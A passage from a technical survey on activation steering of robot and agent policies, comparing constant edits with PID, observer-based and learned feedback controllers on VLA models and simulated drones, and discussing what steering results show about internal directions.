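| This activation sets a goal | One edit produces different moves from different squares, all towards the edited place, and the agent returns there after a push | The edit favours the same move everywhere |
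| This activation stores a plan | A brief edit leaves the next moves unchanged and alters the later move it refers to | The edit works only while the experimenter repeats it |
| The agent evaluates its plans | Blocking a planned route changes the stored plan before the agent reaches the obstacle | The agent changes direction only when it reaches the obstacle |

The maze agent meets most of the second criterion. Its edited activation produced different moves at different squares, but Mini and colleagues scored paths from the usual starting position, so how the agent responds to being pushed off its path remains to be tested. An experimenter could move the agent into a side branch while the edit is active and check whether it turns round.

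The planted paths in Sokoban come closest to meeting the third criterion. The missing experiment would use many levels with two equally good routes that separate several moves ahead. The experimenter would write a single turn into the agent's memory before the first move, then leave the network alone. The turn would favour one route in half of the levels and the other route in the rest. An equally large random edit would serve as the control. If the agent takes the planted turn much more often than the other one, and its earlier moves are the same in both conditions, the stored turn guided a move made several observations later.

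## Adjusting an intervention by feedback during a rollout

Most of the experimenters described so far fixed the strength of an edit before the rollout. They can instead measure the robot's behaviour or an internal signal during the rollout, compare it with a target, and set the next edit from the difference. This often steers a policy with less damage than a constant edit, but makes the result harder to interpret.

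### Why a constant strength misses its target

Häon and colleagues set the activations of their chosen neurons to the same value at every step. In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved about 28% further on average with the neurons chosen for "fast" than with those chosen for "slow". On the real arm, "low" and "slow" steering had clear effects, but "high" and "fast" steering gave results close to the unsteered policy's. They suggest that the model may already represent its usual movements as high and fast.

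The effect of a constant edit depends on how strongly the policy corrects it. In the first small loop, halving the policy's gain doubles the shift that an offset of 0.2 causes, from 0.4 to 0.8. If the policy doesn't correct the arm's height at all, the arm rises by 0.2 at every step. An edit whose strength was tuned in one phase of a task can therefore be much too strong in another.

Overwriting a neuron can also destabilise the loop. If the neuron's activation normally falls as the arm rises, holding it constant removes part of the policy's own correction.

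### Setting the edit from the error

The usual rule is the *PID controller*, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With the error eₜ defined as the target minus the measured value, the edit at step t is

αₜ = K_P eₜ + K_I (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the accumulated error and the third to how fast the error is changing. The experimenter chooses the gain for each term.

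Suppose the target is 4 cm above the arm's usual path. The policy removes half of any deviation at each step, and each unit of the edit raises the arm by 1 cm, so x′ = 0.5x + α. The table uses K_P = 0.5, K_I = 0.25 and K_D = 0.

| Step | Height above usual path (cm) | Error | Sum of errors | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 1.81 |
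| 3 | 3.44 | 0.56 | 6.31 | 1.86 |
| Long run | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2.00 |

Without the integral term, the arm would stop at 2 cm, where the error of 2 produces an edit of 1 that just offsets the policy's correction. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes common ways of steering language models as proportional controllers and shows that they leave the same kind of steady error. A higher gain shrinks the error but can make the loop unstable. With K_P = 1.6 and no integral term, the arm swings up and down, farther each time.

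A policy with memory can also counteract the controller. Suppose the policy has its own integral term, like the earlier example that added 0.1x to its memory at every step. The arm then settles at 2.9 cm, short of the target, while the edit grows by about 0.3 at every step. The height looks stable, so the problem would show only in a record of the edit.

### Steering height and speed from measured behaviour

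Babu and colleagues applied this rule to OpenVLA in their method CTRL-STEER. They measured the height or speed of the robot's hand and wrote the controller's output into ten neurons associated with motion. They set the gains to 4, 0.5 and 1 and kept the edit between 0 and 20. The targets were twice the hand's starting height and a speed of 30 cm/s. They used reinforcement learning to train a second controller separately for each task. It set a different value for each neuron, and its reward combined height or speed with task success.

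The table averages their results over four LIBERO suites.

| Steering | Success, height | Average height | Success, speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Constant, 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Constant, 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Constant, 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
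| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Both controllers avoided the collapse that a constant 20 caused. But neither raised the average height or speed, and a constant 5 preserved success about as well as PID. Babu and colleagues point out that averages include slow, low phases such as grasping, but the 95th percentile of height and the average excess over 20 cm/s were also almost the same with PID as without steering.

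The controller may have preserved success mainly by making weak edits. If it measured error in cm/s, the average error of about 16 would make the proportional term alone 64, so the edit would stay at its limit of 20 and the policy would have failed almost every time, as it did with a constant edit of 20. The controller probably used other units, such as metres per second, which would make its edits much smaller. A fairer test of feedback would compare the controller with a constant edit equal to the controller's average edit.

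Feedback looks better on pick-and-place tasks from another dataset, BridgeData V2. PID raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and success from 40% to 45.8%. The learned controller raised them further, to 21.4 cm/s and 48.9%. A constant intervention of 20 gave the highest speed, 25.2 cm/s, but only 14.9% success.

With a fixed height target, the error is largest when the hand is lowest, so the proportional term pushes up hardest during a grasp. Applying the target only while the robot carries the object would avoid this.

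### Steering an internal reading

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure a signal inside the network. They train a linear probe, which they call an *observer*, to estimate a quantity such as lift height from a layer's activations, averaged over token positions:

reading = w·x + b

If the reading is inside the target range, they leave the activations alone. Otherwise they add the smallest change that brings it to the nearest limit:

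change = (limit − reading) w / |w|²

For example, suppose the reading is 14 cm, the upper limit is 10 cm and w = (3, 4). The change is −4 × (3, 4)/25, or (−0.48, −0.64), which lowers the reading to 10 cm. The controller repeats the calculation whenever the policy processes a new observation.

The table compares this method, applied to π0.5, with the constant steering of Häon and colleagues. The bottle results come from 100 simulated rollouts per method, and the other results from 50 on a real robot.

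| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Constant | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a bottle by its base | 28% | 3% | 73% |
| Grip a mug by its handle | 14% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 94% | 100% |

In another simulated test, constant steering kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of rollouts but never kept it above 20 cm. The observer-based controller met both limits far more often and still completed most tasks.

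These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of feedback, because the methods also use different directions. Buurmeijer and colleagues fit their direction to labelled rollouts, while the constant method selects neurons by the words they make more likely. A closer comparison would add a constant amount along w.

The formula guarantees that the observer's reading stays in the target range, but not that the robot behaves as intended. In the mug task, the robot still gripped the rim in 13 of 50 rollouts, even though the controller kept the reading in that range. Buurmeijer and colleagues also make this distinction, treating the ability to read a feature and the ability to control it as independent.

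In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) compared feedback with constant addition. Both methods used feature directions built by contrasting activations from normal inputs with activations from disturbed ones, such as images from a shifted camera. The feedback controller measures the feature's strength at each layer and corrects it through the following layers. In the world-action model Cosmos-Policy, success with a shifted camera was 46.0% without steering, 49.3% with constant addition and 59.3% with feedback. With noisy images, however, constant addition did better, at 67.3% compared with 58.7%. In LingBot-VA, constant addition lowered success on noisy images from 59.0% to 38.0%, while feedback lowered it only to 56.0%. Hong and colleagues had predicted that LingBot-VA would be hard to steer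 because normal and disturbed inputs were difficult to separate in its activations.

### Steering a team of drones

In *Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, or CLAE, a second network learns how to edit the policy. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, used it on eight simulated drones that share a policy for reaching goals without collisions. They selected a few SAE features and edited each one at every step:

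z′ = mz + c

z is the feature's activation, and the second network chooses the multiplier m and offset c. That network's inputs include the selected features, its previous edit, and task measurements such as the gap between a drone's actual and target velocities. Reinforcement learning trains this network while the original policy stays fixed.

The three tasks were to follow a velocity profile, to fly in squares of four, and to avoid surveillance cameras. Each result is an average over 1,000 environments.

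| Edit | Velocity error (m/s) | Formation error | Camera sightings | Episodes without collision, camera task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 0.280 | 3,597 | 99.1% |
| Constant, one SAE feature | 0.305 | 0.466 | not tested | not tested |
| Learned offset only | 0.129 | 0.096 | 1,261 | 45.8% |
| Learned multiplier and offset | 0.085 | 0.086 | 1,151 | 96.5% |

Replacing the activations with the SAE's unedited reconstruction left the formation error at 0.284, so the improvement came from the edits. But the constant edit was not trained on the task's reward, so the table does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of training.

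The camera task is the most informative for interpretation. The original policy had never encountered cameras, and Das and colleagues say it does not directly represent avoiding them. They selected features related to sideways motion, changes of heading and clearance from obstacles. The second network received the drone's distance from the camera zones and edited those features to steer the drone around the zones. Sightings fell by two thirds even though the edited features did not represent cameras.

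### What good control says about a direction

A feedback controller can hide the difference between a good direction and a poor one. In the 4 cm example, suppose a constant edit of 2 along the original direction raises the arm 4 cm, while the same edit along another direction raises it only 1 cm. With the same PID gains, the arm reaches 4 cm using either direction, but the weaker one takes longer and needs a final edit of 8. Reaching the target shows that the edit can move the arm, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents height.

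A report should first give the size of the edit relative to how much activations normally vary along the edited direction. If the controller has to push activations far outside their normal range, it may be disrupting the network in a way that happens to raise the arm.

Next, the experimenter can turn the controller off and measure the fixed-state effect of a small edit in many recorded states. Buurmeijer and colleagues ran this kind of test on two other VLA models and found that stronger edits along w generally produced larger changes in the matching command. The effect should have the same sign wherever the direction is supposed to mean the same thing. This is a demanding test in robotics. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the right steering direction generally depends on the state, because the same change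 in action can have different physical results. A controller can hide this variation by adjusting the strength of the edit.

Random directions should get the same controller, limits and tuning effort as the chosen direction. About half will push the wrong way at first, so the controller would drive the arm away from the target. Flipping those directions beforehand, based on their effect at a fixed state, makes the comparison fair. If many random directions reach the target with edits of similar size, the chosen direction has no special role.

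Side effects show what else the direction changes. An edit meant to raise the arm might also loosen the grip or delay the descent. In the drone experiments, learned offsets alone reduced camera sightings almost as much as the full method, but drones collided in more than half of the episodes. Even with the full method, some drones avoided dense camera coverage by stopping short of their goals.

### Predicting failure is different from preventing it

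A direction can also predict an outcome well but work poorly for changing it. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise failing rollouts from activations in π0.5's action expert. On validation data, the classifiers had an average AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then pushed activations along the classifier's direction, with a strength proportional to the size of the activation. The method does not use an error signal to adjust the strength.

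If the direction represented a cause of failure, pushing against it should help. But Lei and colleagues chose the sign by trial, and in 6 of 15 simulated tasks the chosen sign pushed activations *towards* a higher failure score. Success rose in five of those six, including from 19.3% to 72.7% on a task that involved putting milk in a basket. Both real-robot tasks also pushed towards a higher failure score, and success rose by 20 points in each.

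Feedback is one possible explanation. If the policy activates a recovery signal whenever the arm drifts off course, the signal would predict failure because it appears in rollouts that are going wrong, yet strengthening it could help the arm recover. The labels may also contribute. Lei and colleagues marked a failed rollout as failing from the moment the hand left the region that successful rollouts had passed through, so the classifiers may partly detect where the arm is.

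Across the 15 tasks, steering raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering along a random direction gave 44.0%. The chosen directions clearly affect behaviour, but the gain does not show that they represent failure. On a ketchup task, steering moved some activations from failed rollouts into regions that had contained only activations from successful rollouts, but the success rate stayed at 84.7%.

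The directions also transferred unevenly between versions of the same task. A direction learned in one version of a bowl task raised success in another from 62% to 86%. But a direction learned where the robot confused alphabet soup with butter lowered success from about 59% without steering to 46% in a version where the robot confused the soup with salad dressing. Lei and colleagues suggest that each direction reflects a particular kind of mistake. If so, testing a direction on a task with a different common mistake is a good way to find out what it controls.
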